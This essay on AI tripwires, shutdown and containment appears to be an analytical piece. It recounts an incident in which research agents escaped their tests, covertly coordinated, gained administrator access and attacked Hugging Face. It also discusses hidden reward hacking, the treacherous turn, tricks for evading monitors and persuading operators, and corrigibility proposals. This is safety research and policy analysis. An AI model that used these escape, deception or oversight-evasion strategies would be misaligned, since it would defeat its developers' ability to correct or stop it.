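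Either explanation supports removing the impossible tasks. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the set, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

### What stayed uncertain

METR tested how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the records for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the records included a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, often because the agents' computing environments had been reset.

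OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had held administrator access to some of the systems behind it. METR saw no successful attempt to change or delete messages and thought significant tampering was unlikely, but it hadn't examined transcripts from the days when tampering would have been easiest. A hash chain with copies of its latest hash on another machine would have shown whether any messages had been changed or deleted. METR also never learned why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

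Another reason for doubt is that the AI readers made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain. I trust METR's counts more than its impressions of the agents, because it could check a count against a sample, while the impressions came largely from anecdotes that Sol selected and summarised.

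METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They agreed on the questions with OpenAI, which set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential details. The investigation didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish as much as it did. An investigator who depends on invitations may worry about discouraging future ones, and METR acknowledges that this concern influenced some of its decisions about editing and redaction.

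Investigators also need tools that can process hostile material. According to Elastic, a security company, Hugging Face had to build its timeline with its own AI agents, because the safety guardrails on commercial models blocked them from processing the evidence. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access to Sol without the filters for hacking content. Companies would save time by arranging such access before they need it.

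### The restart of 7 July

OpenAI had stopped and restarted the tests once before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents continued until they overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. The next day, investigators discovered agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, and built a replacement with the known flaws blocked. OpenAI allowed hacking tests to resume on 7 July. The earliest runs METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again.

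The repair fixed the flaws the agents had already used, but they found others. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could reach both the internet and a message board through Artifactory. Replacing the server erased the old messages but left the model unchanged, and it had already learned to look for such opportunities. On 8 July, its agents found a new way to leave notes, and the board was soon busier than before.

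The investigators had some of the right evidence, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the message board at the time. People approving a restart need to see the evidence itself, or at least a list of everything unexplained, because a short summary may mention only the fault that somebody has fixed.

OpenAI has since told the staff it pages about serious alerts that they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run on 27 June continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it, whereas under the new rule somebody would have had to show that it was harmless. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers an alert, which would make the rule a tripwire.

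Its plan also assigns responsibility for approving a restart, but deciding what would justify one is harder. Developers could write the conditions for a restart before the system trips, because once a stopped project is costing money every day, the people waiting to restart it will be inclined to accept almost any fix.

### Retesting until it passes

Bostrom's worry about impatient developers is most serious at this point. Suppose a dangerous system fails a safety test. Its developers make a small change that leaves it just as dangerous, test it again, and repeat this until it passes. If the system has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least once in ten tries is

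1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If a dangerous system has a 10% chance of passing on each try, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. To keep that chance to 10% over ten tries, each test would have to let the system through only about 1% of the time. A dangerous system can pass this way even if every change made between tests is a sincere attempt at a repair. A report that includes only the final result will look the same as one from a system that passed the first time.

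When a repaired system passes the test, the chance that it is still dangerous depends on how likely the repair was to work. Suppose the system was certainly dangerous before the repair, and the test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones. If the developers understood the cause well enough to give the repair a 30% chance of working, a system that passes has about a 21% chance of still being dangerous. If they changed something almost at random, with a 5% chance of success, that chance is 68%. A good record therefore gives developers more reason to trust a pass on the next test, because it helps them choose a repair with a reasonable chance of working.

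The tests may not be independent either. In July, some agents near the end of their runs performed experiments likely to ruin their own results, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. After submitting its answer, one managed to send back part of the command that started the scorer, which later agents could use. Developers who retest a system should therefore clear any storage it shared with earlier versions, and set aside some tests that they never consult while making repairs.

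Conitzer describes a similar danger with a failsafe that a sufficiently capable AI is supposed to trigger. Developers would defeat the failsafe's purpose if they responded to each shutdown by making the next one harder to trigger. He thinks turning the system back on could make sense if they first studied the event and learned something that made them comfortable proceeding. But he expects that even careful developers who fix each problem in turn will eventually encounter a dangerous ability they hadn't anticipated.

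### Training against the evidence

Developers who find incriminating reasoning in a record may want to train the model not to produce such reasoning. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A model they were training on programming tasks had learned to cheat by making the tests pass without writing working code. It often stated this plan in its chain of thought, where a second model could easily find it.

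The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. This reduced cheating somewhat at first, but with further training the model learned to leave its intention to cheat out of the text. The monitor then flagged less cheating, although much of it continued. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to the chain of thought, even though this means tolerating some unwanted reasoning.

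The July records are some evidence for that advice. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their actions, yet they discussed the deception openly in their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. It couldn't test the idea, and the agents may have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning.

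OpenAI now plans to use automatic graders more widely during training to discourage unsafe behaviour. Graders that judge only actions put less direct pressure on the model's reasoning, but the model can still learn to make its actions look innocent. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to decide whether to stop. If the monitor used in training shows an improvement and the separate one doesn't, the repair has probably taught the model to avoid detection.

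### The "proceed" key

Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, learned to dismiss its safety stops. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events. The manufacturer had removed some of the mechanical protections used in earlier models and relied on software instead.

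The machine had two kinds of stop. A "suspend" required a full reset, but after a "pause" the operator could continue the treatment by pressing the P key, for "proceed". The machine allowed this up to five times before it forced a full reset. Its error messages were little more than numbers, and the manual didn't explain them. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 stops for dose-rate faults on some days. Pauses were nearly always just a nuisance, so operators had good reason to see them that way.

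In March 1986, a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, paused during a treatment and showed "Malfunction 54". Its display showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, when he had received an enormous overdose. The operator pressed P to continue, the machine fired again, and the patient died five months later.

Engineers examined the machine but couldn't reproduce the fault, and the hospital put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same message appeared during the treatment of another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked at the controls until they could reproduce the fault. It occurred when the operator corrected a treatment setting quickly, and the engineers had probably typed too slowly to trigger it.

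Babcock and colleagues fear that AI developers will ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to raise false alarms, "to disastrous effect". The Therac-25 case supports their concern and suggests how to design a restart. A tripwire should report in plain words what it detected, and restarting should take more effort than pressing a key. Developers shouldn't assume a fault is fixed because they couldn't reproduce it. These measures would make false alarms take more work to handle, so developers would have more reason to reduce them, preferably by improving the detector.

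### Pauses and restarts in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one get ahead. But in a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the company wouldn't have to pause in the situation where developers are most tempted to take risks.

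Yet companies did pause some work that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, whose own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

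In hindsight, OpenAI's restart in August doesn't look like a success. OpenAI paused again about three weeks after the large run resumed, because of the 20 September incident, in which the automatic stop failed. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI resumed on 1 October.

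These pauses are evidence that a company under heavy competition can stop expensive work for days or weeks. They are weaker evidence that it would stop in time, since each pause followed an incident. In every case, the company also decided for itself when it had done enough to restart. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Such evaluators could examine the records before a restart without waiting for an invitation, but they would need some power to delay the restart.

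Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. The decision was impressive because OpenAI accepted the commercial cost of acting on a bad result before release.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more aware of when it was being tested, so better test results alone wouldn't prove that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Outsiders would also need to know what OpenAI changed, how many versions it tested in between, and how each scored.

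## Whether a superintelligence could defeat its tripwires

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a record that people could eventually understand, and OpenAI got another chance. A superintelligence might allow neither. The case for thinking that it would defeat its tripwires has four premises:

1. It has a reason to avoid shutdown.
2. It can work out that tripwires exist, even if nobody has told it.
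3. It is better than the tripwires' designers at the skills it needs to get past them.
4. People may not get a second chance after one failure.

If all four are true, developers can't rely on tripwires to hold such a system, however well they worked on weaker ones.

The first premise comes from the argument that an AI is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who predicts that machines with a badly chosen objective "will resist attempts to switch them off". The argument applies to most goals but not all, and the evidence from current models is mixed. The second premise is nearly certain for any system that learned from human writing, because the literature on tripwires is public.

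The third premise depends on which skills the system has. Babcock and colleagues remark that Deep Blue, a superhuman chess player, was no match for people even at tic-tac-toe. They link several of the "cognitive superpowers" listed by Bostrom, including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technology research, to escape. On the fourth premise, people get a second chance if the system does only limited damage before they stop it, but they may not if it spreads beyond their reach.

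The argument is worrying even to someone who doubts every premise a little. A person who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should think there is a 41% chance that all of them are true, which is far too high if the tripwire is the last safeguard.

### Four ways to fail

A system can get past a working tripwire by never meeting the condition that sets it off. It might behave perfectly until its developers can no longer stop it, or do harm through work that nobody has forbidden. If engineers ask it to design a chip, for example, it could include a flaw to use years later.

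The system could also disable the tripwire. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues looked up common sandboxing products in a public database of software flaws. Every major product they checked had a critical flaw reported in the previous two years, and people were still finding new ones often enough to suggest that many more remained. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could withstand a smarter-than-human attacker. The agents in the July attack escaped from their test environment even though their abilities were well below superhuman.

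The system might also act faster than the shutdown. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that if a self-improving AI starts a new version before anyone has finished checking it, an unchecked version is in control. Suppose the AI produces a new version every hour and each check takes six hours. Each check would then finish five hours after the AI had replaced the version being checked. Developers can prevent this by making the AI wait for each check before starting the new version, but it would then spend six hours waiting for every hour it spent improving.

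Finally, the system might persuade the people in charge. Conitzer notes that leaving a shutdown to humans works only if they judge the situation well and act on their judgement. A superintelligence could mislead them about the danger, or use offers and threats to stop them from acting. An automatic tripwire takes the decision away from whoever is on duty, but people still choose its threshold, approve the restart, and can remove it.

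Babcock and colleagues see an advantage for the defenders in how few people need to deal with the AI directly, because a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But those people could face "extremely clever trickery", and an action that looks as harmless as plugging in a cable could free the AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Sam Altman, who expects AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. If he is right, a system could persuade someone to let it past a tripwire before it could defeat one in any other way.

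One remedy is to divide authority. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that separating duties and requiring approvals through independent channels prevents an AI from gaining control through one conversation or one corrupted operator. This is less useful if the AI wrote the report on which all the approvers rely.

### The treacherous turn

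The treacherous turn is the most troubling way to avoid setting off a tripwire. An AI's makers will retrain it or shut it down if it reveals, while it is weak, that its goals conflict with theirs. An AI with such goals that plans ahead will therefore cooperate until it is strong enough to win, and then pursue them. Until then, its makers will see the same good behaviour they would see from a friendly AI.

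This is why a clean test record is weak evidence. Passing many tests would be reassuring if a hostile AI misbehaved at a fixed rate, as in the earlier example of the coding assistant. But a hostile AI that waits until it can succeed passes every test, as a friendly AI does. If developers initially see a 20% chance that their AI is hostile, their estimate should still be 20% after 100 tests or 100,000.

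A fall in the number of incidents can be misleading. A weak hostile AI might make clumsy attempts to escape, which its makers notice and correct. As it becomes more capable, it might realize that such attempts fail and stop making them. Incidents would also fall if the corrections had made the AI friendly, so the decline alone doesn't show which has happened.

Waiting is risky for the AI as well, because its makers may replace it. Suppose an attempt to take over would have a 10% chance of success this year, 50% next year and 90% the year after. If the attempt fails, or its makers replace it first, the AI gets nothing. With a 20% chance of replacement each year, an AI that plans to act in the third year has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 58% chance of success overall, so it waits. Faster replacement changes its plan:

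| Chance of replacement each year | Best year to act | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Third | 90% | 58% |
| 60% | Second | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | First | 10% | 10% |

Frequent replacement therefore makes early, weak attempts more attractive, and those are the ones a tripwire is most likely to catch. But this works only if the AI cares about making the attempt itself. An AI that expects its successor to share its goals loses little by being replaced and can leave the attempt to the successor. Developers can't rule out shared goals if they build each model by much the same methods as the last.

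### A perfect checker and the halting problem

Since good behaviour proves little, developers might prefer to examine the AI's program to work out whether it will ever do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can determine this for every program.

They imagine a checker called Harm that, given any program *R* and any input *D*, always finishes and correctly answers whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans. For a superintelligence, *D* is the state of the world. A second procedure, Control, blocks the program if the answer is yes and otherwise lets it run.

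The proof depends on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem:

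1. Take any program *T* with input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't affect anyone. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to run a routine that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* stops, and does none if *T* runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If it answers yes, *T* stops. If it answers no, *T* never stops.
5. Harm has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

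For example, *T* could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. A perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether this version of HaltHarm was safe.

To extend the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run and has at least one way to harm people. No single procedure could then correctly judge in every situation whether it would cause harm. Citing a related theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953, they add that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.

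### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not a cautious one whose only mistakes are refusing harmless programs. Suppose a checker simulates each program for up to a billion steps and approves only those that finish in that time without doing harm. The Goldbach program either reaches the harmful routine within a billion steps or is still running when the simulation stops, and the checker refuses it in both cases. The checker never approves a harmful program as long as its simulation is accurate. But it also refuses every harmless program that needs more than a billion steps.

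Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this checker by requiring Control to allow a program if and only if it is harmless. They accept that in practice people would have to tolerate a small rate of error. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports. The release quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, calling the containment algorithm "unusable". A time limit would make such an algorithm usable, but it would refuse more programs.

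A cautious checker could block very valuable work, such as a superintelligence's search for a cure for a disease, because the search might need to run for months. The simulation would also have to predict how the AI's actions affected the real world, and the checker would have to recognise harm. These two requirements are probably greater obstacles than the halting problem.

A tripwire has an easier task, because it doesn't have to predict whether a program will ever cause harm. It could let HaltHarm run and cut the power when the harmful routine began. This works because HaltHarm has one clearly labeled harmful routine, but real harm might result from a series of ordinary steps, or appear long after the last of them.

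*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The original paper's "busy beaver" example supports this objection. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols possible for its size before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, yet mathematicians had found them for every size below five states.

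CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, though it concedes that AI systems may remain unpredictable in practice. Such a restriction would rule out a lot of useful work, since coding agents constantly write and run new programs. The point about particular programs applies better to the tripwire, which can be short. Engineers might be able to prove that the tripwire cuts the power whenever it receives a certain signal, even if they can prove nothing about the AI.

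The physicist Matthew Fox concludes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that Rice's theorem can't settle in general whether people could decide if an arbitrary machine is contained. If he is right, deciding this may be logically possible, though nobody has a method for doing it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI. They propose building AIs from operations that engineers have already proven to be aligned, with a guarantee that the AI always stops. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a proof covers one fixed system, not what the system becomes after it modifies itself. He concludes that the proof can stay valid only for a system that has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

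His last step seems too strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a language model's parameters can stay the same while it responds to new instructions and examples. A fixed model can therefore handle a wide range of work, so developers could ban self-modification without losing most of the model's usefulness. They would still have to watch any external memory, because notes the system leaves itself can change what it does later.

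Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a checker can be fooled if it examines a limited number of situations and approves any system that behaves well in all of them. He constructs a system that behaves well in exactly those situations and badly in all others. This requires knowing which situations the checker examines, so developers can make the weakness harder to exploit by choosing them at random and keeping them secret. But a system that waits for one real chance to win might misbehave in only one situation in a billion, and random tests would almost certainly miss it.

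He dismisses checkers that sometimes reject safe systems, arguing that they give no better grounds for trust. But a tripwire that stops a safe system has only raised a false alarm, which is far less serious than letting a dangerous system through.

Other writers draw broader conclusions from the same mathematics. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* claims to prove that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But some tripwires need only recognise an event when it occurs, just as a smoke detector doesn't need to predict how a fire will spread. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues from several fields that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI, though he also helped write Babcock's guidelines for containment. His argument may well be right, but it leaves open how much partial control people could have and for how long.

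### Pulling the plug

Brian Clegg and Kevin Kelly, the two sceptics quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, would rely on people to switch off a dangerous AI or reprogram it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* agrees that switching an AI off is practical and effective in many settings, particularly for a model running on known machines. It works if people notice the danger in time and can reach all the components, and if stopping them doesn't create a greater hazard.

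A superintelligence could interfere with each of these conditions. It could hide the danger, run in several countries at once, or take over work that nobody else can do. Clegg would shut down the power station if necessary, but that would cut off everyone else who uses it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* imagined that stopping an AI that had spread everywhere would take a worldwide blackout lasting days, and that years of depression and millions of deaths would follow. This is only a guess, but officials who believed even part of it would hesitate, and the AI wouldn't need to disable the switch. A tripwire would act automatically, but the same officials probably wouldn't connect one to the power grid.

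Kelly wrote that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted, and that people would change the algorithms if one did. The first claim has been out of date since the July attack. The second gained some support, because OpenAI could still pause its models and change how it trained and monitored them. Kelly's confidence is reasonable for an AI that makes visible mistakes, but a treacherous AI would give its makers no reason to reprogram it until it could stop them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Bostrom's view that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences".

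### Hiding the tripwires

An AI can't easily evade a tripwire it knows nothing about. Babcock and colleagues argue that secrecy is more practical here than in ordinary computer security, because researchers control everything a contained AI learns. They propose withholding personal details of its makers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for its own hardware. They also propose boundaries inside the containment system, so that the AI could not disable its tripwires or find out what they detect.

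Suppose an AI has to get through four layers of containment. Each layer has ten routes, three of which have a hidden tripwire. If the AI can't tell which routes have tripwires, it has a 70% chance of getting through each layer and a 0.7⁴ = 24% chance of getting through all four. If it knew which routes to avoid, it would get through every time.

However, researchers now train most leading models on vast collections of text, which include a great deal about psychology, hacking and AI safety. They could train a model on less, but it would probably be less capable. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge another conflict, which is that an AI that learns what people value needs information about them that could also help it manipulate them.

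They also don't assume that an AI would learn only what its makers gave it. An AI that can run experiments might discover how its surroundings work, as humans did. They contrast Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligent mind could infer much of how the world works from very little data with the view of Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that this takes a lot of gradual observation. If George is right, hiding information could delay an escape for a long time. However, even a perfectly hidden tripwire won't catch an AI that suspects it is there and behaves well for that reason.

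### Barriers with nothing to hack

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom put more trust in simple, inert barriers because they give intelligence less to exploit. An AI might find a flaw in a firewall or a weakness in a guard, but a concrete wall or a missing data cable has no software to exploit and no person to persuade.

Luuk challenges the common assumption that every complex system has a fatal flaw and that a superintelligence will find it. He accepts that if this were true, attempts to control a superintelligence would be futile and only its good goals could keep people safe. But he denies that intelligence alone makes it true. The AI would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and it would have to act before anyone responded. These conditions depend on how people build the system around it.

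He therefore recommends physical keys and compulsory delays for the most dangerous actions. Suppose an attack takes a human expert 100 hours and a superintelligence one hour. If one step needs an approval that takes 24 hours, the totals become 124 and 25 hours. The AI's speed advantage falls from 100 times to about five times, and the people guarding the system have a day to notice the attack.

Luuk tested the idea with simulated agents that made discoveries by choosing what to try next. The more intelligent an agent was, the more often it chose the best option available. A superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one in a purely digital setting, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed a slow approval.

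The result depends heavily on how the simulation defines intelligence. Its agents choose from a fixed list of options and always wait for approval. A real superintelligence might think of an option not on the list, or deceive the person who gives approval. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems. He also warns that his safeguards can fail where an AI needs no physical step, as with financial transfers at machine speed.

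Another weakness of simple barriers is that useful work has to pass through them. A completely sealed-off AI is harmless but useless. Limiting it to yes-or-no answers leaves no room for a persuasive speech, but 20 such answers would still let it choose among about a million designs, one of which might contain a trap. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a monitor simple enough to verify will have blind spots, while one able to understand everything the AI does would be as hard to verify as the AI. For example, a temperature limit on a processor is very hard to cheat, but it doesn't show what the processor is computing.

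### Catching a weaker system first

Developers may never have to surprise a mature superintelligence if they catch earlier versions of it. This is most plausible in what Babcock and colleagues call a soft takeoff, in which ability grows gradually and developers can learn from experiments as it does. In a hard takeoff, ability rises sharply after some critical point, perhaps because the AI has become good at improving itself.

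Luuk gives a reason to expect the slower kind, at least where progress depends on the physical world. A superintelligence might think of the right experiment immediately, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow or for someone to build the equipment. Purely digital progress doesn't have these delays, and much AI research consists of writing and running software.

A tripwire can catch a hostile system only while the system is willing to act but too weak to succeed. This period could last for several generations of models in a soft takeoff, but in a hard takeoff it could begin and end between two tests. The July attack is encouraging because people discovered it before the agents did lasting, large-scale harm. But those agents discussed their plans openly, so they are poor evidence about a system that has decided to wait.

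Catching misbehavior early makes later systems safer only if developers find out why the system misbehaved, instead of just training it until they no longer see it misbehave.

### Three levels of ability

The case for tripwires is strongest for a system below human level. Such a system may misjudge where the tripwires are, or not think about them at all, and people can usually undo what it does. Babcock and colleagues suggest "light" containment at this level, using firewalls, virtual machines and other convenient tools, partly to prevent an escape before researchers notice they have made a breakthrough. But a system can be below human level in most respects and well above it in hacking. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in hardened software, which is a reason to choose containment based on a system's strongest relevant skill, not its average skill.

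A system roughly equal to its designers could anticipate many of their ideas and could also outnumber them. A thousand copies working ten times as fast as a person could do 10,000 person-days of work each day, 500 times as much as a security team of 20. The defenders would still have some advantages, because they choose the hardware and can shut everything down after one false step by the AI. For systems at this level, Babcock and colleagues propose "medium" containment, with specialised hardware, extra outside supervision that developers test with drills, and measures to stop the AI from learning about its researchers from one run to the next. They think responsible developers would accept this if costs stayed within the same order of magnitude.

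All four premises of the argument are strongest for a mature superintelligence. Developers couldn't test their tripwires against it in advance, because no weaker system would attack them in the same way. Babcock and colleagues would accept only "heavy" containment, which there are strong theoretical reasons to consider unbreakable. Their examples are putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place, using encryption that hides the data even from the computer processing it, and limiting the system to a few yes-or-no answers in a securely shuffled order. They expect developers in a competitive race to reject such measures because anyone who used them would fall behind.

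In a 2012 paper cited by Alfonseca and colleagues, Yampolskiy argued that an AI should never leave its box. That would be prudent if every developer complied, but a box that holds for a year may still fail within fifty. Babcock and colleagues don't regard containment as a long-term solution either. They want it to protect people while researchers test AIs and try to develop ones that share human values or help their makers correct them.

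## Systems designed to want their own shutdown

Most goals give an AI a reason to stay on, and so a reason to defeat tripwires that would shut it down. Some researchers have tried to remove that reason by changing the AI's goal instead of strengthening the tripwires. They have proposed making the AI indifferent to its own shutdown, or making it want to be shut down.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an AI lets people alter it or switch it off, and doesn't deceive them to prevent this. It repairs a broken off-switch, or at least reports the fault, and it builds new systems only if people can switch those off too. Soares and colleagues want the AI to have no reason to deceive its makers. They object to relying on penalties for deception, because an AI with something to gain from deceiving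 its makers would look for a trick that the penalties didn't cover.

### Compensation for being switched off

Suppose developers give an AI two goals: to do ordinary work as long as nobody presses a shutdown button, and to shut down safely once somebody does. If the AI values shutdown less than work, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it values shutdown more, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Developers could set the two values equal at the start, but the values would become unequal as soon as the AI's prospects changed.

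Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pictured a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the explosives or the guard, and he asked what would change if it were indifferent. Soares and colleagues examine a version of his technique, which pays the AI compensation when somebody presses the button:

compensation = value expected from work if nobody presses − value expected from shutdown if somebody does.

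If work is worth 100 to the AI and shutdown is worth 10, the compensation is 90, and the AI ends up with 100 either way. If work becomes worth 150, the compensation rises to 140. In this model, the AI won't give up any work to change the chance that somebody presses the button, and it still shuts down when they do.

But it won't give up any work to keep the button effective either. Suppose the AI is writing software for the heavy machines on a building site. It can make them stop when somebody presses the button, which takes a little extra work, or it can leave that out:

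| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value of work if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Value of shutdown if somebody presses | 10 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The AI prefers machines that ignore the button because the compensation fully makes up for the disastrous shutdown, and it would do so even if the shutdown were worth minus a million. An AI like this wouldn't attack a tripwire, but it would let one stop working if maintaining it took any effort or resources. People can maintain a tripwire they built themselves, especially on separate hardware, but adding one to every program the AI writes would be much harder.

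Compensation can also give the AI a reason to get the button pressed after bad luck. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The AI could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value if nobody presses it becomes 10, and the compensation raises the tails case to 10 as well. An AI that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues think calculating the compensation differently might fix this problem, but consider the neglect of the button harder to fix.

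The difficulty may extend beyond this formula. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

### Uncertainty about what people want

An AI might also leave its off-switch alone because it expects people to use the switch well. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever a certain human wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, because she allows the action only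 if it is good. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, provided she is a good judge. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, it prefers waiting to acting only if her chance of misjudging the action is below 40%, which is its own chance of being wrong. The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. A superintelligence might consider all of its makers just as unfit to have one.

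Others have questioned how far the result extends. Sven Neth called his 2025 paper on the subject *Off-switching not guaranteed*, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites him for the point that shutting down an AI may be harder than it appears. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that the result can fail even if the human is perfectly rational. In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion program suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

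| Her computer | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the program for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the other program. The AI therefore has a good reason to bypass a rational person whose interests it shares. If it could tell her everything it knew, it could safely leave every decision to her. But a superintelligence might know far more than it could explain, and Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can make an AI defer less than no communication would.

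### Making shutdown the goal

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied when an agent would seek its own death, using AIXI, a mathematical model of a universal learner that no computer could run. A dead agent receives no more rewards, which the model treats as a reward of 0 for ever. They show that a version of the agent that knows how its environment works avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward would normally not change such an agent's choices, but here it can make an agent that avoided death seek it, because the reward for death stays at 0.

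They tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. Such an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Nobody would have to specify a trip condition, so there would be none for the agent to subvert. They also warn that a suicidal agent is dangerous in itself, and that it is hard to design a safe way for it to end its existence.

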